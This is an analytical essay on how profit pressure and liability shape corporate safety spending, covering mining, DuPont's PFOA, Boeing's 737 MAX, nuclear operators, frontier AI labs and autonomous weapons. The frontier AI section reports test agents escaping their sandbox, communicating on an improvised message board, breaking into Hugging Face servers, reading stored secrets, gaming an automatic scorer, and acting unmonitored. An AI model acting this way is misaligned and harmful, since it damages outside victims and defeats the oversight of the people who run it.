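A simple calculation suggests why mines behaved differently. Suppose a day's stoppage for maintenance would lower the chance of an accident that halts production for thirty days. The maintenance is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 1 in 30, whether a day's production is worth $20,000 or $60,000. Now suppose that production continues after an accident and the company pays a fixed $1m in compensation. The maintenance then has to lower the chance by more than 2 percentage points if a day's production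 is worth $20,000, and by more than 6 if it is worth $60,000. Most injuries don't close a mine, so a high metal price raises the cost of stopping for maintenance but has little effect on the cost of an accident.

| Industry | What happened under stronger profit pressure or weaker liability | What limited or increased the company's own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | No visible harm, perhaps an improvement | A shutdown stops all revenue from the reactor |
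| Metal mines | More injuries when prices rose | Work usually continues after an injury |
| Nursing homes | More deaths | Government pays most of the bill, and patients rarely react to poor ratings |
| Industrial plants that emit toxic chemicals | More toxic waste in the ground | Clean-up costs come later, and the subsidiary may be unable to pay |
| Emissions testing | Higher pass rates where rivals were close | Customers prefer the lenient garage |

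Inspectors help most when their findings cost the company money. A nuclear regulator can keep a reactor shut over a hidden defect, so the company loses revenue before the defect causes an accident. US nursing homes are inspected too, and the government publishes a rating of up to five stars for each home. But Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that patients respond to these ratings weakly or not at all, so a bad rating costs a home little. The government supplies about three-quarters of an average home's revenue, and quality fell most in the homes that depended most on Medicare. A buyer that doesn't suffer from a product's faults puts little pressure on the seller to prevent them, unless it checks for them.

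It also matters whether anyone can trace the harm to its cause. An injured miner knows where the accident happened, and workers may demand higher wages from an employer with a bad record. In the nursing homes, nobody could tell which of the residents who died would have lived in another home, and researchers found the extra deaths only by comparing millions of records. Harm from landfill waste is even harder to trace, because people may fall ill years later and their illnesses could have many other causes.

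A company can guard against one danger and neglect another in the same plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* reports that after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, US nuclear owners spent many millions of dollars on portable pumps and generators to help prevent a meltdown. They spent nothing on filters that would reduce the harm to people nearby if a reactor melted down anyway. By then the owner would have lost the reactor, so the filters would have protected only other people. The organisation campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, and two spending decisions are not a statistical test, but the contrast is what the theory predicts.

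For weapons, the nearest equivalent to a reactor shutdown is an order to stop using a model after a malfunction. If an army grounds every drone of one type and suspends further purchases, the maker loses money immediately, so it has good reason to find faults early. This incentive depends on which malfunctions lead the army to ground the drones. An army would probably do so if a drone exploded on launch, but it might not even record a malfunction in which a drone struck an empty farmhouse.

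### Disasters too rare to count

None of these datasets contains a harm on the scale of a large war, and some contain few serious accidents of any kind. The average airline in Rose's study had one fatal accident about every six years. Her records cover 726 airline-years, which implies around 120 fatal accidents, but she could still estimate profit's effect on fatal accidents only roughly. This is partly why she relied mostly on a count that included nonfatal accidents.

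The worst accidents are too rare for a count of them to show which owners are safer. Suppose 100 reactors run for twenty years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown every year. The expected number of meltdowns is 0.2. If careless new owners doubled the risk, it would rise to 0.4. The chance of no meltdowns would be 82 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second, so a clean record does little to distinguish careful owners from careless ones.

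Researchers therefore count small failures and assume that disasters rise and fall with them. This is reasonable when an ordinary fault, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown, could grow into a disaster if nobody dealt with it in time, but much less reasonable when the danger comes from a combination of circumstances that never occurs in normal use. For example, two countries' automated defences could each have an excellent service record and still trigger each other. A company might work hard to reduce everyday faults, because customers notice them, and do nothing about that risk.

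Of these findings, those on liability probably apply best to autonomous weapons. In Texas, and among the subsidiaries that the *Bestfoods* ruling affected, the response came mostly from companies that might have been unable to pay for the harm they caused. If the harm is large enough, every company is in that position, including the biggest arms manufacturers. Liability should therefore affect them in the same direction, but these studies give no basis for estimating how much. A driller knows that each well will eventually need plugging and roughly what that will cost. A manager who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe may respond less to a change in liability, or not at all.

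The evidence from nuclear power applies less well here, because the fear of losing a plant motivates its owner to guard against losses only up to the plant's value.

Most of these companies were also subject to safety rules throughout the period of study. Rose noted that market incentives alone would determine airlines' safety spending only if federal standards were lower than the level the airlines preferred. Her estimates, like most of the others, therefore measure the effect of profit pressure on companies that already have to meet a legal minimum. The effect could well be larger where no minimum exists or is enforced, but these industries provide no example from which to measure it.

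## Case histories: chemicals, aviation, nuclear power and frontier AI

For half a century, the American chemical company DuPont faced almost no minimum legal standards for handling PFOA, a chemical it used to make the non-stick coating Teflon. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep using chemicals already on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had evidence of a substantial risk. In practice, the EPA could get that evidence only from the companies.

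Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, reconstructed DuPont's decisions from thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits.

### DuPont's decision in 1984

DuPont knew by the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s it also knew that PFOA doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the foetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then checked the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but didn't tell the authorities or the neighbours. Three years later its employees quietly collected tap water near the West Virginia plant, and some of the samples contained PFOA.

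In May 1984 the heads of DuPont's business units met to choose between giving up PFOA, burning the waste in a new incinerator, and carrying on as before. The medical and legal departments preferred to give it up. The executives carried on, and afterwards the company more than doubled production. Shapira and Zingales estimated what was at stake, converting every sum to its value in 1984:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
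|---|---|
| DuPont's future profit from using PFOA | about $1.1bn |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbours without an incinerator | $369m |
| Legal payments that DuPont eventually made | about $100m |
| Building and running the incinerator | $18.8m |

With the incinerator, DuPont could have kept the profit and prevented much of the harm for about a twentieth of what the harm cost. The $369m estimate of that harm is deliberately low because it excludes environmental damage, people outside the six nearest water districts, and every disease except the six that an independent scientific panel linked to PFOA.

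In the accident model's terms, *H* was at least $369m and *L* about $100m, even though the victims won. Delay explains much of the gap. DuPont paid over $1.1bn in all: about $470m in 2005, mostly for a class action and medical monitoring, and $670m in 2017 to settle about 3,500 individual lawsuits. Discounted at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8 percent, the 2017 payment was worth only about $31m when the executives met.

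Executives who cared only about the wealth of DuPont's owners should have built the $18.8m incinerator if they saw more than a 19 percent chance of having to make the $100m in legal payments, since 19 percent of $100m is about the cost of the incinerator. The $18.8m appears to assume that the incinerator would run forever. If it had stopped in 2013, when DuPont gave up PFOA, the threshold would be about 15 percent. But Shapira and Zingales discounted DuPont's profits at 17.1 percent, and if the executives had discounted the incinerator and the legal payments at the same rate, the threshold would be about 42 percent.

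Shapira and Zingales doubt that the executives thought their chance of being caught was as high as 19 percent. They point to four unlikely events that led to the large settlements. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case because of a family connection. DuPont's own lawyer wrote candid emails before people understood that a court could demand them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people. If each event had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four was about 6 percent.

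That figure underestimates the chance of getting caught, because it counts only the way DuPont was actually caught. A leak from 3M or a different lawsuit might also have exposed the company. The EPA's records are better evidence. In 1991 the agency offered reduced penalties to companies that reported risks late, and it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. An executive in 1984 could reasonably have expected to keep the secret for a long time.

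It is also possible that some executives didn't believe they were doing much harm. The official who wrote up the meeting recorded a consensus that low long-term exposure was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that the documents don't clearly prove a conscious decision to harm anyone, but point out that the write-up left out important findings. DuPont also chose not to learn more. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA further, the company decided to "do the study after we are sued".

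The DuPont executives who made the decision in the 1980s hardly suffered for it. By the time newspapers covered PFOA, they had died, retired or gone unmentioned. DuPont later spun off the division responsible, which may make it harder for future victims to collect compensation.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

DuPont's neighbours went decades without knowing what was in their water, but Boeing could hardly hide the crashes of its new 737 MAX airliner. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the airliner crashed twice within five months, killing 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019.

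Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, after American Airlines ordered fuel-saving jets from Boeing's rival Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane carried two. In both crashes, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

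Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software came on unexpectedly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing continued to assume that airline pilots would respond within four seconds.

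Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1m per plane, or $200m on 200 planes, if Southwest's pilots needed such training. A prominent mention of MCAS in the pilots' manuals would have made the regulator more likely to require the training, and Boeing left MCAS out of them. Nobody outside the company knows what a safer design would have cost, but the eventual repair included comparing the two sensors.

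The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), authorises some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf. At least four of them knew about the test pilot's slow response, and none told the FAA. The committee's staff blamed this conflict of interest, production pressure and a culture of concealment, among other factors. According to Business Jet Traveler, they also found that the FAA had missed its own chances to change the course of the plane's development. Democrats wrote the report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, but Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

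That admission was part of a deal in which the Justice Department suspended a criminal fraud case in return for $2.5bn. Only $243.6m of that was a criminal fine, while $1.77bn went to airlines and $500m to the victims' families. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and a judge rejected the guilty plea the two sides then negotiated. In another deal in 2025, Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1bn, and that November the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request. Some of the families asked an appeals court to revive it.

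Boeing lost far more money because it couldn't deliver its best-selling jet. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put the losses in the billions, and Boeing itself estimated them at over $18bn in January 2020. At $10m per life, the 346 deaths come to about $3.5bn. Even if we also count the airlines' losses, Boeing seems to have borne a large part, perhaps most, of the harm it caused.

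The externality theory explains Boeing's case poorly. A company that expected to lose $18bn from a crash would have had ample reason to compare two sensors. More likely, Boeing's engineers badly underestimated the probability of a crash, and its managers cared more about a schedule they would answer for that year than about an accident that might never happen. Rivalry with Airbus made the schedule tighter. The chief executive lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62m in pension benefits and shares. A larger fine would probably have changed little, because the company already stood to lose much more from a crash than from any fine.

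### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. They repeated a mistake that operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had made eighteen months earlier. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, had warned that the same error at full power could uncover the core. He wanted the company to send its customers new instructions, which would have cost almost nothing, but it had not done so before the accident.

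The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people living nearby. The owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months and faced a clean-up that cost about $1bn. Its undamaged reactor next door stayed shut until 1985. The accident also hurt other companies, because it turned many people against nuclear power and led the federal regulator to impose expensive new requirements on every plant.

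Nine months later the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in Atlanta. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and watch the staff at work. They grade the plant from 1 to 5 and report in confidence to its chief executive. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how the chief executives learned one another's grades at a yearly meeting, where those with bad grades were embarrassed in front of the people whose reactors they endangered. The industry's insurer gave the grades financial weight by making membership a condition of cover.

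The institute could also act against a member that ignored it. For years it had complained to the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then criticised the managers in a letter to the company's board, and the two top executives soon left.

This is good evidence against a strong version of the underinvestment claim. The companies paid for inspections that the law didn't require and accepted criticism from their peers. In the race models, each company cuts safety partly because it ignores the losses its accidents impose on the others. The institute's members made one another take those losses into account without a tax or a lawsuit. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, although stricter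 federal rules probably explain part of the drop.

But the nuclear companies acted only after an accident, and several circumstances made cooperation easy. Most of them had a monopoly in their own region, so they could share what they knew without losing customers. There were only a few dozen of them, and none could move a reactor or hide it from inspectors. The federal regulator could also shut a plant down if persuasion failed. Drone companies, by contrast, bid against each other for the same contracts and keep their designs secret, and they may gain orders if a rival's drone hits the wrong house.

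The system also failed at least once, at Davis-Besse itself. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The owner, FirstEnergy, had asked to postpone the inspection that would have revealed the damage, and the regulator had agreed to a shorter delay. The institute's inspectors had also missed the problem. The plant stood idle for two years. Repairs and replacement power cost around $600m, compared with about $33m in federal penalties. FirstEnergy seems to have thought a few weeks of production were worth the risk, even though the damage threatened its own reactor.

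### Frontier AI developers in 2026

Companies that train the most capable AI models made their safety promises before any comparable accident. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now relies instead on regular risk reports and a list of public goals, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

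The change fits Gan's model, in which a lab that slows down alone loses almost all its chance of winning the prize but removes only part of the danger. It also shows that a voluntary promise offers little protection once it becomes expensive to keep, because the company that made it can withdraw it.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's later technical report. In May, an OpenAI team had seen one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the message board, and the staff on duty decided to let the test continue.

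The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code. They also got into accounts belonging to customers of other companies. OpenAI found that its training had probably encouraged such behaviour. In one case, an agent exploited a security flaw to copy the program it was supposed to recreate, and the automatic scoring rewarded it for a correct answer.

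The harm to Hugging Face and the other victims was an externality, because they had no part in the tests. But the agents also harmed OpenAI. They read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, stored in its internal systems and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Even a company with no concern for anyone else would have wanted to stop them. By late August, OpenAI had also received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, though how much it will finally pay is unknown.

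Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into real systems. The earliest incident was in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had given the models internet access. It later admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" about behaviour this serious.

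Both companies then held back some of their work:

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | What the company held back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks of training on models meant for release; its largest planned training run, until 28 August |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Tests suggesting that its Astra model could be dangerously good at hacking | Parts of Astra's development and its release |
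| Anthropic, summer | Discovery of its own models' break-ins | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training, for several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | Internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's planned public release in October |

These decisions were expensive. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring now uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a lasting expense, unlike a pause. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Neither company would have done this if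 it always preferred short-term profit to safety.

The timing supports a less favourable reading. Three of the five decisions followed an incident, and OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before the first one but had not stopped the tests. The pauses were also partial. Work on customer products continued in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI gave no dollar figure for what it lost.

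The two decisions about Astra models are the best evidence in the companies' favour, because OpenAI acted on test results. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and Axios reports that OpenAI's own safety framework, which dates from 2023, required the company to slow down. That earlier commitment seems to have worked. But OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger had passed. Twenty-five days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release and called Astra the company's most aligned model to date. Before the end of the month, OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. OpenAI gave up a planned launch before any known accident with that model, which the underinvestment claim does not predict. But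 the decision came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when regulators and reporters were watching the company closely.

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had directed teams of agents to try to break out of its improved defences, and that they reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had repaired. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI safety, had found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

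Some failures had little to do with money. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the chats went unfiltered for eleven months, although Anthropic had already built the filters and was using them elsewhere. Running them on the contractors' chats would have cost something, but the gap looks more like an oversight than an attempt to save money. Competition can still cause oversights by leaving staff less time to check, but nothing published about this one shows that it did.

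### What cases can prove

The DuPont case disproves the claim that a respected company with a reputation to protect will always prevent serious harm when prevention is cheap. The Atlanta institute disproves the claim that rival companies never pay for safety beyond the legal minimum. Neither case shows how often companies behave in these ways. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because standard theories made it an unlikely offender, and they make no claim about how common such conduct is.

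Suppose 1,000 companies faced a choice like DuPont's, and 900 built the incinerator while 100 did not. If courts later exposed five of the 100, historians would have five sets of documents, all from careless companies. A reader might conclude that carelessness was normal, when the true rate was 10 percent. But the record would omit the other 95 companies that did harm and were never caught, so someone who counted only known disasters would put the rate at half a percent.

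Hindsight also distorts how we read the documents. The test pilot's ten seconds and the alarm of 27 June stand out because we know what followed. Any large engineering project produces many warnings, and most come to nothing. To judge whether Boeing or OpenAI was unusually careless, we would need to know how many similar warnings their staff received and what they did about the others. DuPont is easier to judge because its executives knew of a specific remedy and its price.

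The evidence also depends on who selects the documents. DuPont's opponents obtained its files through the courts, but most of what is known about the AI incidents comes from the companies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings of May and June fell outside that period, and the public knows about them because OpenAI chose to describe them. That counts in OpenAI's favour, but outsiders can't tell whether it left anything else out.

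Successful prevention leaves even less of a record. The Atlanta institute keeps its grades confidential, so researchers can't easily match them with later accidents. A company that cancels a dangerous product has little reason to announce it. GPT-6.1 Astra became a partial exception only because a newspaper found out. An arms company that abandoned an unsafe drone would probably have to keep the reason secret.

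## Who pays when an autonomous weapon goes wrong

DuPont and Boeing paid for some of the harm they caused because victims, customers or prosecutors could take them to court. A company that builds weapons for the US government is much harder to sue. Unlike an airline or a buyer of oil, the government may approve the design, run the tests, keep the results secret and decide where to use the weapon. The maker of a weapon that goes wrong may lose money only if the government notices and objects.

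### The government contractor defense

In April 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky. He argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, because it opened outwards against the pressure of the water and other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

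1. The US government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court derived this rule, which Congress never passed, from a law that protects the government from lawsuits over its policy choices, such as which helicopter design to use. *Covering the Contractors* (Bellinger, Anderson and Pei, 2017), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, explains the economic part of the Court's reasoning. If families could sue the builder instead, builders would raise their prices to cover the damages, and the government would end up paying anyway.

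In Shavell's theory, that price rise is useful because it steers buyers towards safer products, but under the *Boyle* rule the price doesn't include the cost of the harm.

The Court added the third condition because a company could otherwise gain by keeping quiet about a danger. But the condition covers only dangers the company knows about. Suppose $2m of extra trials might reveal a fault in a drone whose design the government has approved. If the maker finds the fault and reports it, it owes no damages but may delay its own contract. If it finds the fault and hides it, victims can sue. If it never runs the trials, it owes nothing even when the fault kills someone, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to run them.

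Justice William Brennan made a similar objection in his dissent. He wrote that the government's approval might be just a "rubber stamp" from an official who hadn't noticed the defect, and that the company would escape liability even for an obvious defect, as long as it had missed the defect too. Boyle's father had proposed a stricter rule. A company that played a real part in the design would have escaped liability only if it had told the government about the risks and alternative designs it knew of, and the government had clearly chosen to go ahead. The majority rejected this rule, partly because it might discourage companies from helping with design.

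### Soldiers and foreign civilians

Under an older rule, the *Feres* doctrine, US soldiers can't sue the government for injuries they suffer in the course of military service. If a drone attacks the unit that launched it and the maker meets the three conditions, the soldiers can't win damages from the government or the maker.

Civilians abroad face more obstacles. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which calls for a ban on autonomous weapons, lists three exceptions to the law that lets people sue the US government. They cover policy decisions (probably including the choice of weapons), combat in wartime, and claims that arise in a foreign country. The families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655, which the US warship *Vincennes* shot down by mistake in 1988, lost their case because of the combat exception. An appeals court gave the same protection to the company that made the ship's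 air-defence system. The court reasoned, in Bellinger and colleagues' summary, that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force.

Human Rights Watch argued that victims would struggle to prove a defect even if nobody had immunity. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but an autonomous weapon that kills a civilian may have worked as designed, because the laws of war allow some incidental civilian deaths. The victim's family would need experts to examine the software, which the government could withhold as a state secret.

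Part of this analysis is now out of date. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor blew himself up at a US base in Afghanistan, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the blast, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the attacker. Lower courts dismissed the case because it arose from combat. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained of. The dissenters argued that such lawsuits would let US state courts interfere in how the federal government fights a war. According to an August 2026 Congressional Research Service summary, the decision also overturned the tests that federal appeals courts in Washington and Philadelphia had used to protect contractors in war zones.

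Hencely was an American soldier, and his case concerned the supervision of staff at a base. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a foreign civilian hit by a drone in combat. If an officer launched the drone at a crowded street, a court could attribute the deaths to a military decision and dismiss a case against the maker. If a software fault steered the drone there, the maker's position looks more like Fluor's. Many real cases would probably involve both a military decision and a software fault.

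### When the company designs the weapon

The *Boyle* rule suits a helicopter whose design officials specify in detail, including the hatch. Human Rights Watch expected armed forces to be as closely involved in designing autonomous weapons, which would usually make the manufacturers immune. But some companies now design drones themselves and sell them ready-made.

The Court said in 1988 that an official who orders stock helicopters by model number hasn't chosen which way the hatch opens, so the maker can't claim that the government wanted it that way. It took the same view of an air conditioner contract that specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build the unit. The 2026 decision repeated both points.

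A contract for an autonomous drone could easily resemble the one for the air conditioner. It might require a range of 20 kilometres and a hit rate of 90 percent without specifying how the software should tell an army truck from a bus. If the drone then attacks a bus, the company may find it hard to show that the government approved that part of the design. This depends largely on how closely officials reviewed it. Bellinger and colleagues report that courts look for a real "back and forth" between the company and the government. In 2008, for example, an appeals court protected the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, after examining how officials had settled its chemical specifications.

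Skubisz-Gonzalez, in *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?*, doubts that the test works for new technology that several companies develop in turn. His example is an army headset that adds digital images to what a soldier sees. Microsoft won the contract in 2018, and the arms company Anduril took it over in April 2025, putting its own software on Microsoft's hardware. The army judged the headset only by whether soldiers accepted it, but government auditors found that the product description didn't specify how to measure acceptance. If the headset fails in the field, it is unclear which company is responsible, or whether either had specifications precise enough to protect the company from liability.

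The makers of ready-made weapons therefore have weaker legal protection than Sikorsky had, which counts against the claim that nobody can make them pay. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* says that victims may now proceed by showing that what the company did differed from what the government wanted. An injured American soldier might be able to show this. The family of a civilian killed abroad would need to know which company made the weapon and what its contract said, and even then a start-up might not be able to pay them. Makers can probably still expect to pay close to nothing in damages for those deaths.

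### What armies want from their weapons

If courts put little pressure on a weapon maker to make its products safe, most of that pressure has to come from its customer. An officer who thinks a drone might attack his own troops won't fly it, and an army has no use for drones its officers won't fly. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued more generally that the more unsafe a technology is, the less reason people have to build or use it.

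On his account, people will still use a very unsafe technology if each unit greatly benefits its user at little personal risk but puts outsiders at great risk, and if the technology becomes safer only slowly. Most products don't meet all these conditions. Nuclear weapons come closer, because a state that fears invasion will accept unusual dangers to deter it.

The history of American nuclear bombers supports both sides. In the 1960s the United States kept bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground. Officials knew this meant more accidents and weighed that risk against the military advantage. In January 1968 one of the bombers crashed near a US base in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. There was no nuclear explosion, but the crash scattered plutonium over the ice.

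Denmark's declared policy was to have no nuclear weapons on its territory, but it had no safer deterrent to offer the Americans. The United States soon stopped the flights and relied more on missiles and submarines. The American interest in avoiding accidents eventually made the arsenal safer. Until then, Denmark shared the danger of the flights but had little power to stop them.

### Three kinds of safety

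A military buyer's self-interest best protects its own troops, because soldiers notice when a drone attacks a friendly vehicle and the army can switch to another supplier. The army doesn't always switch in time, because the officials who choose a weapon rarely use it in battle. Malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam were among the scandals that led Congress to create an independent weapons-testing office in 1983, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

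Armies also have some selfish reasons to protect civilians. A drone that hits a farmhouse by mistake wastes its warhead. Civilian deaths can alienate allies and help the enemy recruit, and an army defending its own towns risks hitting the people it is fighting for. But an army's interests diverge from those of civilians when protecting them makes the weapon less effective.

Suppose a drone attacks a vehicle only when its software is sufficiently confident that the vehicle is military. With invented figures for 100 flights:

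| Confidence required | Enemy trucks hit | Civilian vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 8 |
| 95% | 55 | 2 |

The stricter setting spares six civilian vehicles but lets 15 more trucks escape. An army will choose the stricter setting only if it considers hitting one civilian vehicle at least two and a half times as bad as letting one truck escape. Otherwise, the army will think a company that insists on that setting is selling a worse product.

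The last kind of safety is stability between states, such as preventing two countries' automated defences from triggering each other. A government has a strong interest in not starting a war by accident, but it counts only the harm to its own country. Suppose an accidental war would cost each of two countries $1tn and the rest of the world $2tn. An automated defence that raised the yearly chance of such a war by 0.1 percentage points would cause $4bn of expected harm a year, but only $1bn of that would fall on the buyer. If the buyer valued faster reactions to a surprise attack at $2bn a year, it would buy the system.

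In practice the buyer may not account for even its own share of the risk. Nobody can measure a 0.1 percent chance of a kind of war that has never happened, and a company can't show a customer that its product makes such a war less likely. The danger also depends on the rival's software, which neither the company nor the buyer can examine. A built-in pause for a human to check the alarm would help, but the buyer wants an automated defence largely because it reacts without that delay. A company can therefore expect little reward for spending money on this kind of safety.

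### Whether the buyer can detect poor safety

An army that wants safe weapons also needs to be able to tell which weapons are safe. In the United States, the armed services have their own test teams, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of major weapons under realistic conditions. The office is separate from the services because the people in charge of a weapon programme usually want the weapon to pass.

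In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. According to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, he said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that made it harder to deploy weapons quickly, and the department expected to save more than $300m a year. The order reduced authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though only 82 civilians were working there at the time. By September 2025 the number of posts had risen to 45, Military Times (2026) reports.

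The effects are the subject of GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. It gives this breakdown of the civilian posts, although the figures for May 2025 add up to only 89:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
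| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |

Ten of the 15 restored posts went to space and cyber, while most drones presumably fall under land, naval or air warfare. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Even with the shorter list, the office now has about one post for every four programmes, compared with one for every two before the cuts. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing.

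The remaining staff told GAO they had to oversee more programmes, some outside their expertise. The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, a serious loss for testing drones that have to work under jamming. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months after the order stopped a support contract. They feared the services would avoid testing by using a fast-track purchasing route, which normally falls outside the office's legal mandate. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track projects.

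GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. Much of its evidence comes from staff who had just lost most of their colleagues and had reasons to defend the office. GAO also found that the changes had simplified some processes. The problems began before Hegseth. Shelby Oakley, the GAO director responsible for the report, said in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) that weaknesses in testing had persisted under many administrations over 35 years.

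Hegseth has defended his wider reforms by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Less testing could in principle save lives, because soldiers who wait an extra two years for a drone may die for lack of it. But this comparison covers only dangers to soldiers, while civilians in another country bear part of the acquisition risk and may get none of the benefit.

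The office judges weapons on their effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality. A test of effectiveness may show whether a drone hits the right target, but none of the four directly measures harm to civilians or the risk of accidental war. In their letter, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who want Hegseth to reverse the cuts, also warn mainly about service members and taxpayers. Both sides in Washington are arguing largely about the first kind of safety.

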